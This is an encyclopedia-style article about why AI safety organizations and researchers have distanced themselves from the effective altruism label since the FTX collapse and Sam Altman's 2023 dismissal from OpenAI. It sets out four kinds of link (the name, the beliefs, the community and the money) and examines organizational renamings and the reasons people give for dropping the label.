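# Distancing of AI safety organizations and researchers from the effective altruism label

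## Effective altruism, AI safety and how they came to be linked

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, dating from about 2009, whose members use evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others, and act on them. In the 2010s it supplied much of the early money, staff and arguments for work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ruining the reputation of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then EA's best-known donor. Since then, many AI safety organizations, researchers and AI company employees have stopped using the EA label, or acknowledge some connection to the movement but say they aren't members.

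Effective altruism began with charitable giving. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the idea as treating charity like a math problem. MacAskill also co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers with the same aim. Neither group had a good word for its supporters, and the label that people now drop began as a branding decision. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) quotes an October 2011 email in which MacAskill told colleagues that "'Do-gooder' is the current term, and it sucks." He and over a dozen others then tried combining "altruism" with words like "effective", "efficient" and "rational". MacAskill later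 explained that the team was just starting to see the importance of good marketing.

EA is a project and makes no claim about which acts are right. People often equate it with utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right only if no available act would produce more well-being, but someone who gives a tenth of their income to a malaria charity can count as an effective altruist while holding moral views quite different from utilitarianism. Members also disagree about where the money should go, with global health, farm animals and risks to humanity's survival as the main candidates.

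The AI safety field consists of the people and organizations working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI through research, policy or campaigning. Much of their work concerns existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Existential Risks* as those whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as horrible but endurable rather than existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

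Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. A stronger version holds that it is the most important one. Longtermists have an extra reason to fear extinction, because it would not only end the lives of everyone now alive but also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

### Older worries about AI

People worried about intelligent machines long before EA existed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we give a task to a machine we cannot easily interrupt, we should be sure its purpose is the one we really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person could design a still better machine, which could then do the same. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention humans would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough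 to tell us how to keep it under control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. He at first hoped to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI, but changed course after concluding that it would be dangerous by default. Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and from 2009 Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong brought the subject to readers well outside universities. These circles began to overlap with the charity-minded founders of EA only around the end of the 2000s. The concern is about half a century older than the movement, although most of the money and jobs came later.

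### From cause prioritization to AI

What brought AI into EA was cause prioritization, the practice of comparing whole problems before choosing a charity or a career within one of them. Effective altruists usually compare problems by their scale (how much good it would do to solve them), their neglectedness (how few resources they already get) and their tractability (how much of the problem extra resources would solve). The method can be written as a product:

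good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

The final term, neglectedness, explains much of AI's appeal as a cause. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10 percent in a field that has $10 million, but by only 0.01 percent in a field that has $10 billion. In the early 2010s a few small institutes did most of the world's work on catastrophic AI risk, so by this reasoning one more donor or researcher would make a large difference. The scale of the problem was also very large, since the possible victims included everyone alive and, for longtermists, everyone who might live after them.

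The case for AI safety was weakest on tractability. Charities that hand out malaria nets can cite randomized trials, but nobody could run a trial on averting a catastrophe from a technology that did not yet exist. A large enough estimate of scale will outweigh even a tiny estimate of tractability, but the ranking then depends heavily on a guess, and some members were reluctant to accept this. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP news report, quotes the genetics researcher Nadav Brandes, who found AI's rise as an EA cause "a little bit off-putting" and has since decided that this reaction was "totally wrong".

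The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and spends mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, became the main early funder of AI safety. It reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*), and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. 80,000 Hours steered readers toward AI safety jobs. The EA Global conferences featured technologists alongside the movement's philosophers. Speakers at the 2015 meeting in Mountain View, California, included MacAskill, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Forlini, many followers of EA went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do both enormous good and enormous harm.

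By the end of the decade, a student could read about AI risk on LessWrong or the EA Forum, get career advice from 80,000 Hours, meet an employer at EA Global and earn a first salary funded by an Open Philanthropy grant. Plenty of people entered AI safety by other routes, but for anyone who took this one, the line between EA and the AI safety field was hard to draw. EA was less tied to AI safety than the field was to EA. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health has for many years received much more money than AI.

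### The collapse of FTX

Effective altruism shaped Bankman-Fried's career, and he became one of its funders. MacAskill met him while Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and recommended "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job in order to donate the proceeds. Bankman-Fried went into finance, then cryptocurrency, and launched the FTX Foundation in February 2021. A year later the foundation started the Future Fund, which had longtermist aims and made AI one of its top priorities. MacAskill advised the fund, which had committed about $160 million in grants by September 2022. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff had founded the year before.

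In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay. It had secretly passed customers' money to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later. The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. The bankruptcy estate later recovered enough to repay customers the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the collapse, partly by selling its Anthropic shares.

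The fraud had nothing to do with AI, but it still hurt AI safety groups, because some of them lost expected grants and because they shared the effective altruism label with Bankman-Fried. Scribner describes him as EA's "standard bearer" before his conviction, and eNCA dates the end of the movement's steady growth to 2022.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, a year after FTX failed, the board of OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had begun as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit board still controlled its for-profit arm. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it but gave no examples. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

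Because the board explained so little, other people offered their own explanations. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out that two of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the EA movement. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, publicly asked whether this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down). *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) quoted the remark and tied the episode to FTX, but conceded that nobody could be sure how much EA had contributed.

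Others were less cautious. In *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, traced the board's worries about AI safety to EA's outsized influence in Silicon Valley. The subtitle of a Wall Street Journal article, as listed by the essayist Gwern, presents the firing as a display of "the Influence of Effective Altruism". Even Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and a sympathetic donor, described OpenAI's governance as an EA-motivated scheme and said the crisis had exposed its fragility.

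This explanation does not easily account for the vote. The board had six members, including Altman, so removing him took a majority of four. Toner and McCauley provided two of those votes, and the other two came from Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. D'Angelo had no known tie to the movement, and Roberts could not establish that Sutskever belonged to it.

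The process began with Sutskever, not with the EA-linked directors. Toner testified in 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it started when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, report that Toner attributed the decision to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty rather than to any single act. Sutskever testified that he had weighed such concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

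Toner had given much the same account two years earlier. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it, and that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). McCauley testified about lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Both women were defending their own decision, so their accounts alone would be limited evidence. But Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, who had no vote on the board, also complained under oath of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever, that set out alleged deceptions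 at length.

OpenAI's reconstituted board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal, and the firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI has never released a full report, and the reconstituted board had an interest in closing the matter.

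The summary also seems to separate trust from safety too sharply, since some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, recounts Murati's testimony that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Toner has also said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety procedures.

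That is still far from an EA coup. A director of any philosophy could object to a chief executive misstating whether a product has passed its safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that no nonprofit board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be harmless. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, and his answer assumed that they would prove the facts. Toner's and McCauley's EA background may have made them quicker to act. The evidence does not rule that out, but their actions can be explained without it. The trial did not settle the question, because it concerned OpenAI's turn toward profit. The court dismissed Musk's claims after the jury sided with the company, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

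Most of this testimony emerged two and a half years after the EA explanation began circulating. For anyone working on AI safety in late 2023, the EA name called to mind a convicted fraudster and, fairly or not, a failed boardroom coup.

### Timeline

- 2000: Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute.
- 2009: Ord and MacAskill found Giving What We Can.
- Late 2011: MacAskill and colleagues settle on the name "effective altruism".
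- 2017: Open Philanthropy makes its $30 million grant to OpenAI.
- February 2021: Bankman-Fried launches the FTX Foundation.
- November 2022: FTX files for bankruptcy; OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- May 2023: Hundreds of AI professors and company leaders sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 2 November 2023: A jury convicts Bankman-Fried.
- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within five days.
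- March 2024: OpenAI publishes its summary of the WilmerHale review; Bankman-Fried receives a 25-year sentence.
- 18 November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- May 2026: Former directors and executives testify about Altman's dismissal in Musk's lawsuit, which Musk loses.
- September 2026: Trump administration officials attack EA by name.
- October 2026: EA Global meets in New York, with the movement, in Robinson's words, "on an up right now".

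## What counts as distancing: the name, the beliefs, the community and the money

Distancing from EA means reducing or denying a link to it, and a person or organization can have four kinds of link. The name is the easiest to see. People call themselves effective altruists or put "effective altruism" in the title of a group. The beliefs include EA's general method of comparing problems impartially and following the evidence, as well as particular doctrines such as longtermism. The community means the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), the EA Global conferences, local groups, and the friendships and marriages that come out of them. The money links both the people who live on grants from EA donors and the donors themselves.

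Someone can drop the name, the beliefs, the community or the money and keep the other three. A researcher might stop using the name but still go to the conferences, and a think tank might give up on longtermism while a longtermist donor pays its salaries. News reports tend not to distinguish among the four. An AFP article published by eNCA describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a key figure in EA's early days who "now distances himself from the movement", but its photo caption says he denies "any link". People can distance themselves from a movement by leaving it, whereas a denial of any link is a claim about the past that can be false.

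### Silence, "EA-adjacent", denial and repudiation

The quietest way to distance oneself from EA is to stop mentioning it. Olvera (2026), a former diplomat who attended the movement's 2017 conference, complains in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that much of the movement isn't speaking up while the Trump administration and the press single it out. Silence is very hard to interpret from outside, since a chip-security specialist who never brings up EA may be hiding a connection or may think EA has nothing to do with chips.

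"EA-adjacent" is a self-description that admits some link to EA while declining membership. *Learning from non-EAs who seek to do good* (2022) uses it in this plain, accurate sense, for a writer who had spent a year in close contact with the movement and was still unsure what it was. But since the FTX collapse in November 2022, the term has also become common among people who used to call themselves effective altruists without hesitation and who have kept the same jobs and friends. It can therefore describe someone who is moving closer to the movement or someone who is leaving it. The only way to tell is to look at what the person said before the collapse, and many people never said anything on the record.

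A denial goes further, because the speaker says there is no link, or none worth mentioning. Whether the denial is true often depends on which link the speaker means. Someone who says "I'm not an effective altruist" may be accurately describing how they see themselves. But if someone who has taken EA grants for five years says "I don't have anything to do with effective altruism", they are wrong about the money, however they feel about the label.

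Repudiation, unlike silence, means publicly rejecting EA. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), the philosopher Émile Torres recalls a colleague at a Cambridge research center saying in 2019 that "Effective Altruism is the devil". Torres strongly disagreed, but came to agree within months and now calls the movement a dangerous cult. Other critics, such as Williams (2026) in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, reject EA on narrower grounds. People who repudiate EA are easy to classify because they name what they reject and say why.

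### Why membership is hard to settle

It is harder to say what counts as distancing from EA because EA has no membership list, leader or official spokesperson. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement but doesn't direct it. Giving What We Can has members, but they are people who have taken a giving pledge, and nobody has to sign it to write on the EA Forum or work for an EA charity.

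Some of the vagueness is deliberate. In a short essay, *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, Helen Toner (2014), who later voted to dismiss Altman from OpenAI, argued that the usual questions about membership make no sense. She describes EA as a question, "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to me?", whereas feminism, secularism, Islamism and libertarianism are each an answer to one. Feminists, for example, hold that men and women should be equal, and secularists that the church should have no role in government.

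It follows, Toner argues, that supporters should be ready to drop bed nets, animal rights or the welfare of future generations, since these are the movement's current best guesses. They should also want newcomers to persuade them that some other cause is better. And they should avoid calling themselves "effective altruists", partly for a grammatical reason. "Effective altruism" joins an ordinary adjective to an ordinary noun, so when someone says "I am an effective altruist" to mean "I think effective altruism is important", listeners hear "I am altruistic, and good at it". The label also invites questions that have no useful answer, like how much a person must donate to qualify. Toner suggests "aspiring effective altruist" or "interested in effective altruism" instead. She thinks that if you are honestly trying to work out how to do the most good, there is nothing further to settle about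 whether you count.

The first objection came from a commenter, who pointed out that the question comes with a method: treat everyone's interests as close to equally important, compare options with an open mind, stay humble about the conclusions, argue from evidence, and then act on the result. Toner agreed and said she would add these if she rewrote the essay, though she hadn't meant to give a formal definition and had been trying to change how the movement felt to people. This is a large concession, because plenty of people who want to do good don't accept that a stranger's child matters nearly as much as their own, and they would fail the amended test.

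James Fodor pressed the point much harder five years later in *Effective Altruism is an Ideology, not (just) a Question* (2019). Fodor argues that an ideology favors certain questions and certain methods for answering them, and as a result favors certain answers, and that EA does all three. Fodor says Toner's question is the sort a utilitarian would ask, because it assumes that the value of different causes can be compared and that maximizing good consequences is central. Someone with another moral theory might start by asking what duties we owe to people in extreme poverty, or which oppressive systems cause the most suffering and how to dismantle them. Fodor also says that effective altruists rely almost entirely on experiments, mathematical models and abstract philosophy, and neglect ethnography, historical case studies and even regression analysis.

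To support the claim about favored answers, Fodor applies the standard EA argument for AI safety to other causes. That argument is that experts find the danger plausible, the harm could be enormous, and few people work on it. Fodor makes similar arguments for overthrowing global capitalism, for investigating which religion is true (since some teach that unbelievers will suffer eternally), and for preparing for resource depletion. A search of the EA Forum for "resource depletion" returned nothing. Fodor's complaint is that effective altruists never considered these causes seriously enough to rule them out, though Fodor isn't recommending them.

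The swap is a bit too quick, because Fodor's sketch of the AI argument includes the premise that people can act now to reduce the risk, and none of the three substitutes has a matching premise. An effective altruist could reply that the substitutes fail on this point, since nobody knows how a donor would go about replacing capitalism. But that reply only helps if somebody had checked, and Fodor's searches suggest that hardly anyone had. Fodor still seems to be right on the main point. EA is looser than most ideologies, but it is more than a question because it has preferred methods, a moral outlook and a short list of favorite causes.

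The disagreement determines what a person leaves when they distance themselves from effective altruism. If Toner's original version is correct, a person can truthfully decline the label without changing anything, so an observer learns almost nothing from the refusal. If Fodor is correct, the label implies definite beliefs, and an observer can ask whether the person still holds them.

A more general argument against labels was already familiar in Silicon Valley. In *Keep Your Identity Small*, Graham (2009), a programmer and startup investor, observes that people can argue productively online about baking but not about religion or politics. He thinks this is because people make religion and politics part of their identity and then can't reason about them. He concludes that people should let as few things into their identity as possible, and writes, "The more labels you have for yourself, the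 dumber they make you." This is a hunch, and he offers no data for it.

Graham and Toner give similar advice for different reasons. Graham worries about how a label affects the thinking of the person who wears it, whereas Toner objects to "effective altruist" mostly because of how it sounds to others. Graham allows that "scientist" may be a safe label, because it commits you only to following the evidence, and he compares it to a sign on a cupboard saying that the cupboard must be kept empty. Toner describes EA in nearly the same terms. If she is right, EA falls under Graham's exception and his argument gives nobody a reason to drop the name, though her own point about boasting still stands. His argument applies only if EA is closer to what Fodor describes, with conclusions that members might feel obliged to defend. People who say both "EA is only a question" and "I don't do labels, they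 make you stupid" are therefore relying on two ideas that don't fit together very well.

These arguments are older than the scandals. Later EA Forum posts that link to Toner's essay include a March 2021 request for readers' main reservations about identifying as effective altruists and an August 2022 post titled "Should we call ourselves effective altruists?" At the time of both posts, FTX was still solvent as far as anyone outside it knew. So refusing the label isn't by itself evidence that someone is trying to escape a damaged brand, and some people who refuse it today would have refused it in 2014. Some people still hold this view. At the October 2026 EA Global in New York, an attendee from a Canadian nonprofit told AFP that EA is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement".

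People outside EA usually define it more broadly than insiders do. An organization can reasonably be called EA-linked in two senses. In the narrow sense, it describes itself as EA. In the broad sense, people or bodies with a documented EA history founded it, run it or supply most of its money. Torres uses the broad sense in calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" because Amodei was among the first effective altruists, which is consistent with Anthropic's not using the label. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, goes further than either definition and applies the name "the EA formation" to the whole rationalist community, which grew out of blogs such as Overcoming Bias in 2006 and 2007. Rao's usage would include a programmer who came to worry about AI through LessWrong and never took any interest in charity, though the other definitions would not.

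### What organizations have changed

Organizations leave better records than individuals because a new name has to go on the website. Open Philanthropy made the earliest clear change. By the autumn of 2023, it had renamed its Longtermism team the Global Catastrophic Risks team, as it noted on its hiring page. It had also renamed a group within that team, previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", according to its *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*. The group's new name dropped both "effective altruism" and "longtermism".

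Open Philanthropy defines global catastrophic risks as those that could endanger billions of people. This is broader than Bostrom's definition of existential risk, because it includes a pandemic that killed two billion people even if civilization recovered. It also requires less philosophy, which was the stated reason for the name change. Ajeya Cotra, who led the organization's grants for technical AI safety, discussed the change in October 2023 in *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023), an online question-and-answer session. She wrote that people don't need a longtermist stance to work on risks from AI or engineered diseases, and that the new name reflected no "sharp break" in how the team operated. Her colleague Luke Muehlhauser said that "global catastrophic risks" had been the original name for this part of the organization, and pointed to posts from 2015 and 2018 that used it.

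The rest of the record supports Cotra's account. Open Philanthropy (2023) announced the hiring round on 29 September 2023, and in the same post it advertised for people to make grants in "EA community building" and for EA university groups. The post used the team's new name and gave the old one in a footnote. On its hiring page, Open Philanthropy asked candidates for AI governance jobs to be comfortable with expected value, meaning the habit of multiplying how good or bad an outcome is by how likely it is, and to be broadly sympathetic to the premises of a list of essays on the dangers and importance of advanced AI. So applicants no longer had to accept longtermism, even by implication, but the job still required the same style of reasoning and worry about AI, and the money and community ties had not changed.

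Two years later, on 18 November 2025, the whole organization changed its name from Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving and published two essays about the decision. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), by its communications director, says that for most of its history the staff had worked mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and that outsiders treated the two as the same thing. That was becoming less true, because the organization now also ran funds that pooled money from several donors. A dozen partners had put more than $125 million into a fund against lead poisoning, and a fund for economic growth had over $120 million. The essay gives two lesser reasons. People confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organizations, and "Open" had referred partly to a policy of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which the staff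 had given up as they grew.

The chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave the same main reason in a launch essay for Coefficient Giving (2025), calling the expansion of partnerships "a key reason" for the new name. He wrote that the organization directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025 by November.

Neither essay mentions effective altruism, even though Berger explains at length how the staff choose causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, the same comparison of problems that brought AI into EA. He also says that they "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015. Coefficient Giving was much more direct on the EA Forum, where it raised the question of whether its relationship with EA had changed and answered "Nope." It described EA as "a community of people who share many of our goals" and promised to keep funding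 groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The two essays and the forum post show that Coefficient Giving discussed EA with people who already cared about it and left it out when addressing everyone else. Its beliefs and grants stayed the same. The evidence doesn't establish that it was avoiding EA in the essays to hide the connection. The old name didn't refer to EA, and the growth in outside money is reason enough for the new one. An organization that wanted to hide the connection would hardly have confirmed it on a public forum.

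Coefficient Giving turned its programs into separate funds that outside donors can join, a practical change that may matter more than the name. The old capacity-building team's work is now split between a fund for AI and a fund for catastrophic risks in general, which also holds the grants for EA work on such risks. Another fund pays for EA work on global health and careers. The same people are still doing the same work. But a wealthy donor who cares about AI and dislikes EA can now put money into the AI fund and largely avoid paying for the movement, which was harder when the organization had a single pool of money and one main donor.

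The career-advice group 80,000 Hours kept its name but shifted its focus to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced in March 2025 that the group's new work would go toward helping people make the arrival of AGI safe. The group's own statement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), said that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, that the risks were significant, and that fairly little work had gone into reducing them. Older articles on other careers would stay online.

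That is EA reasoning applied to a new estimate of when AGI will arrive, so it's odd to call it distancing from EA beliefs. But it does change what newcomers learn about. In 2015, someone who came to 80,000 Hours for career advice was likely to hear about malaria, factory farming and AI together, as parts of a single way of thinking. A newcomer today is likely to hear mainly about AI, and could take a job in the field without learning much about the rest. The Centre for Effective Altruism had chosen the other course in August 2024, when it said it would keep a "principles-first" approach.

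Student and city groups can change their names too, though nobody seems to have counted how many have replaced "effective altruism" with something neutral. A group can also avoid the name from the start. Open Philanthropy's 2023 job list separated grants for building the AI safety field from grants for EA university groups, so a student starting an AI safety club could seek money from the same funder without using the EA name.

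The table sets some of these cases side by side.

| Case | Name | Beliefs | Community | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner's advice, 2014 | Avoid "effective altruist" | Kept | Kept | Unaffected |
| Open Philanthropy's teams, 2023 | "EA" and "longtermism" removed from titles | Longtermism optional, method kept | Still hiring for EA groups | Still funding EA groups |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Changed, but never included "EA" | Kept | Kept | Still funding EA, with more outside donors |
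| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | Kept | Kept, applied mainly to AI | No break announced | No break announced |
| Torres, after 2019 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Warns about EA's growing wealth |

Only Torres gave up all four, among those in the table. The organizations changed names or priorities far more readily than they cut off money.

### Hard cases

Suppose a software engineer signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2010, has given away a tenth of her salary ever since, and has never called herself an effective altruist. The phrase didn't exist when she signed. She can honestly say today that she isn't one without distancing herself from anything, because she never used the label and hasn't given up anything else associated with it. But she couldn't honestly say that she has no connection with EA, because two of the movement's founders set up the pledge and she has followed its central recommendation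 for sixteen years.

Some people share EA's beliefs, in that they compare problems by scale and neglectedness and think AI is the most urgent one, but stay away from its forum and conferences. They have distanced themselves from the community only if they used to take part in it. Olvera says that many people now enter AI safety because they care about AI, without coming through EA at all, and it would be a mistake to count them as having distanced themselves. By the same account, many of them would rather not be called "AI safety" either, so the dislike of labels in this field isn't limited to EA. An outsider who sees only that a researcher shares EA's opinions and avoids its conferences can't tell whether that researcher used to attend.

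The most awkward case is an organization that rejects EA in public but depends on grants from an EA funder. It has dropped the name and the beliefs, and perhaps the community, but kept the money. This isn't contradictory. Coefficient Giving was also the first major funder of the movement to build more housing in American cities, and few people would say that a campaign against zoning rules in New York is an EA organization because of who paid for it. Funders don't always expect agreement. Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, said in the *AMA* that its grantees held "a lot of different (and sometimes contradicting) policy opinions". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but anyone can check his claim against what the grantees publish.

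The share of the budget that the grants cover matters. An organization that gets a twentieth of its budget from them could lose them and carry on. One that gets four-fifths is EA-linked in the broad sense whatever its staff believe, because it could close if one foundation changed its mind. Its director can still truthfully say that the staff reject effective altruism, but "We have no ties to effective altruism" would be false, and a reporter could easily show this from the grants database.

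## The reasons people give for dropping the label

People who stop using the EA label give six main reasons. They say that the name hurts their reputation, puts off allies, misdescribes what they think, or makes listeners discount their judgment. Some no longer trust the movement's leaders, and others want to keep one organization's scandal from damaging another. Several of these reasons usually apply to the same person, who may not know which matters most. One EA Forum commenter who sometimes says "EA-adjacent" listed honest disagreement, status, future jobs and being likeable as possible motives, and admitted that people tend to believe whichever explanation flatters them.

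### Guilt by association

One reason people give for dropping the label is reputation. Many people connect EA with Bankman-Fried, and if they think less of anyone who shares a label with him, whatever that person has done, then using the label hurts a safety researcher's reputation. The label also offers little benefit, since the researcher can do the same work without it.

Hardly anyone gives this motive on the record as their own, and it is mostly inferred by other people. The best-known case began with *If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born* (Levy, 2025), a Wired profile of Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Levy that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't identify with the terminology, and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company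 but that EA was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

Two days later, the anonymous EA Forum user burner2 (2025) objected in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* that the ties were strong and easy to check. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who had joined Anthropic that January. burner2 adds that Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and Askell the 67th, and that Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were all early investors. burner2 accepts that Anthropic needn't call itself an EA organization, and guesses that it keeps its distance because of the label's reputation, though neither Daniela Amodei nor Askell gave that reason.

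Reputation is a reason to drop the label only if outsiders have an opinion of EA. In the comments, Matt Reardon, who writes about the movement, claimed that nobody cares about EA except its members and a few bad-faith critics. Another commenter replied that plenty of people in tech associate it with Bankman-Fried and Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. Reardon admitted he had overstated the point, but guessed that at most a fifth of people in tech had heard of EA.

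That guess dates from the spring of 2025, and the reputational argument for dropping the label no longer depends on people remembering FTX. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Forlini reports, and the New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult", according to eNCA.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects the argument for a different reason. In *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, Nanda (2025) announced that he was still an effective altruist and "not EA adjacent". He took FTX as a reminder not to do evil things for clever altruistic reasons, but said it had nothing to do with whether people should look for the most effective ways to do good and act on them. He is right about the logic, but a job candidate who expects to be unfairly judged by association still has a reason to avoid it. Nanda gives people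 a reason to accept that unfair treatment, but leaves open how much of it they would face.

### Allies who share the aim but not the philosophy

In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, Reardon describes the argument that AI safety needs broader support than the EA label can attract, although he has doubts about it. On this view, preventing an AI catastrophe now takes organizations, staff and political alliances on a much larger scale than EA can supply. Many of the people needed accept the aim but would balk at a niche ideology or at moralizing language. They can help without accepting either, so the field should ask them only to share the aim. Reardon grants that labels make broad alliances "unnecessarily difficult" and that nobody has to put their intellectual history up front.

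Holly Elmore of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, came to the work through EA principles and still holds them. But she says PauseAI is not an EA organization because it is for anyone who wants a pause for any reason, including artists who feel ripped off, workers afraid for their jobs and people who distrust AI companies. Another forum user added that if EA looked too influential, these people's own motives might start to look like astroturf, a fake grassroots campaign. Elmore's other reasons are that she finds the EA community hinders her work and that Open Philanthropy, she says, refused to fund PauseAI.

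A commenter familiar with AI safety in Australia and New Zealand estimated that about three-quarters of newcomers to the field there had not come through EA, and was glad of it. The estimate doesn't show that the EA label would have put them off, since they may never have come across it.

The weak point is the assumption that everyone shares the aim. "AI safety" can mean preventing extinction, but also making chatbots less racist or stopping petty scams. Reardon complains that an introductory reading from BlueDot, a group that runs AI safety courses, covers discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before the dangers he worries about most. He has met people who finished the course and seemed unaware that anyone was concerned about existential risk.

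PauseAI can largely avoid this problem because it makes one concrete demand, a pause, which an illustrator and a longtermist can both support. A research institute has to decide every month which problems to work on, and staff who agree only on the words "AI safety" will eventually disagree about that. The argument from breadth is therefore stronger for campaigns than for research.

### A word that misdescribes the speaker

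Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. In *Dan Hendrycks and EA*, an EA Forum discussion of how sincere he was about his relationship to the movement, he said he had found the Bay Area EA community "intellectually dissatisfying" on AI risk since starting his PhD at Berkeley. He said its members complained a lot for the amount they contributed, deferred to one another too much, and used to theorize about deep learning when they should have relied on experiments.

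He also said he was not a "strong axiological longtermist", roughly someone who thinks that how good an action is depends mostly on its effects on the far future. He gives weight to special obligations, such as those people have to their families, and to what people deserve. He said the Bay Area community had been "the only game in town on AI risk for a long time", and he hoped that AI safety would outgrow EA.

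One reason people give for dropping the label is that it can mislead listeners. Many listeners take "effective altruist" to mean a utilitarian, a member of a particular Californian social scene, or someone who expects AI to kill everybody, so a person who is none of these will mislead them by accepting the label. A forum user called conflictaverse compares this to a liberal Episcopalian claiming to be a Christian when talking to someone who has only ever met Mormons. The claim may be true, but the Episcopalian might not have time to explain the difference.

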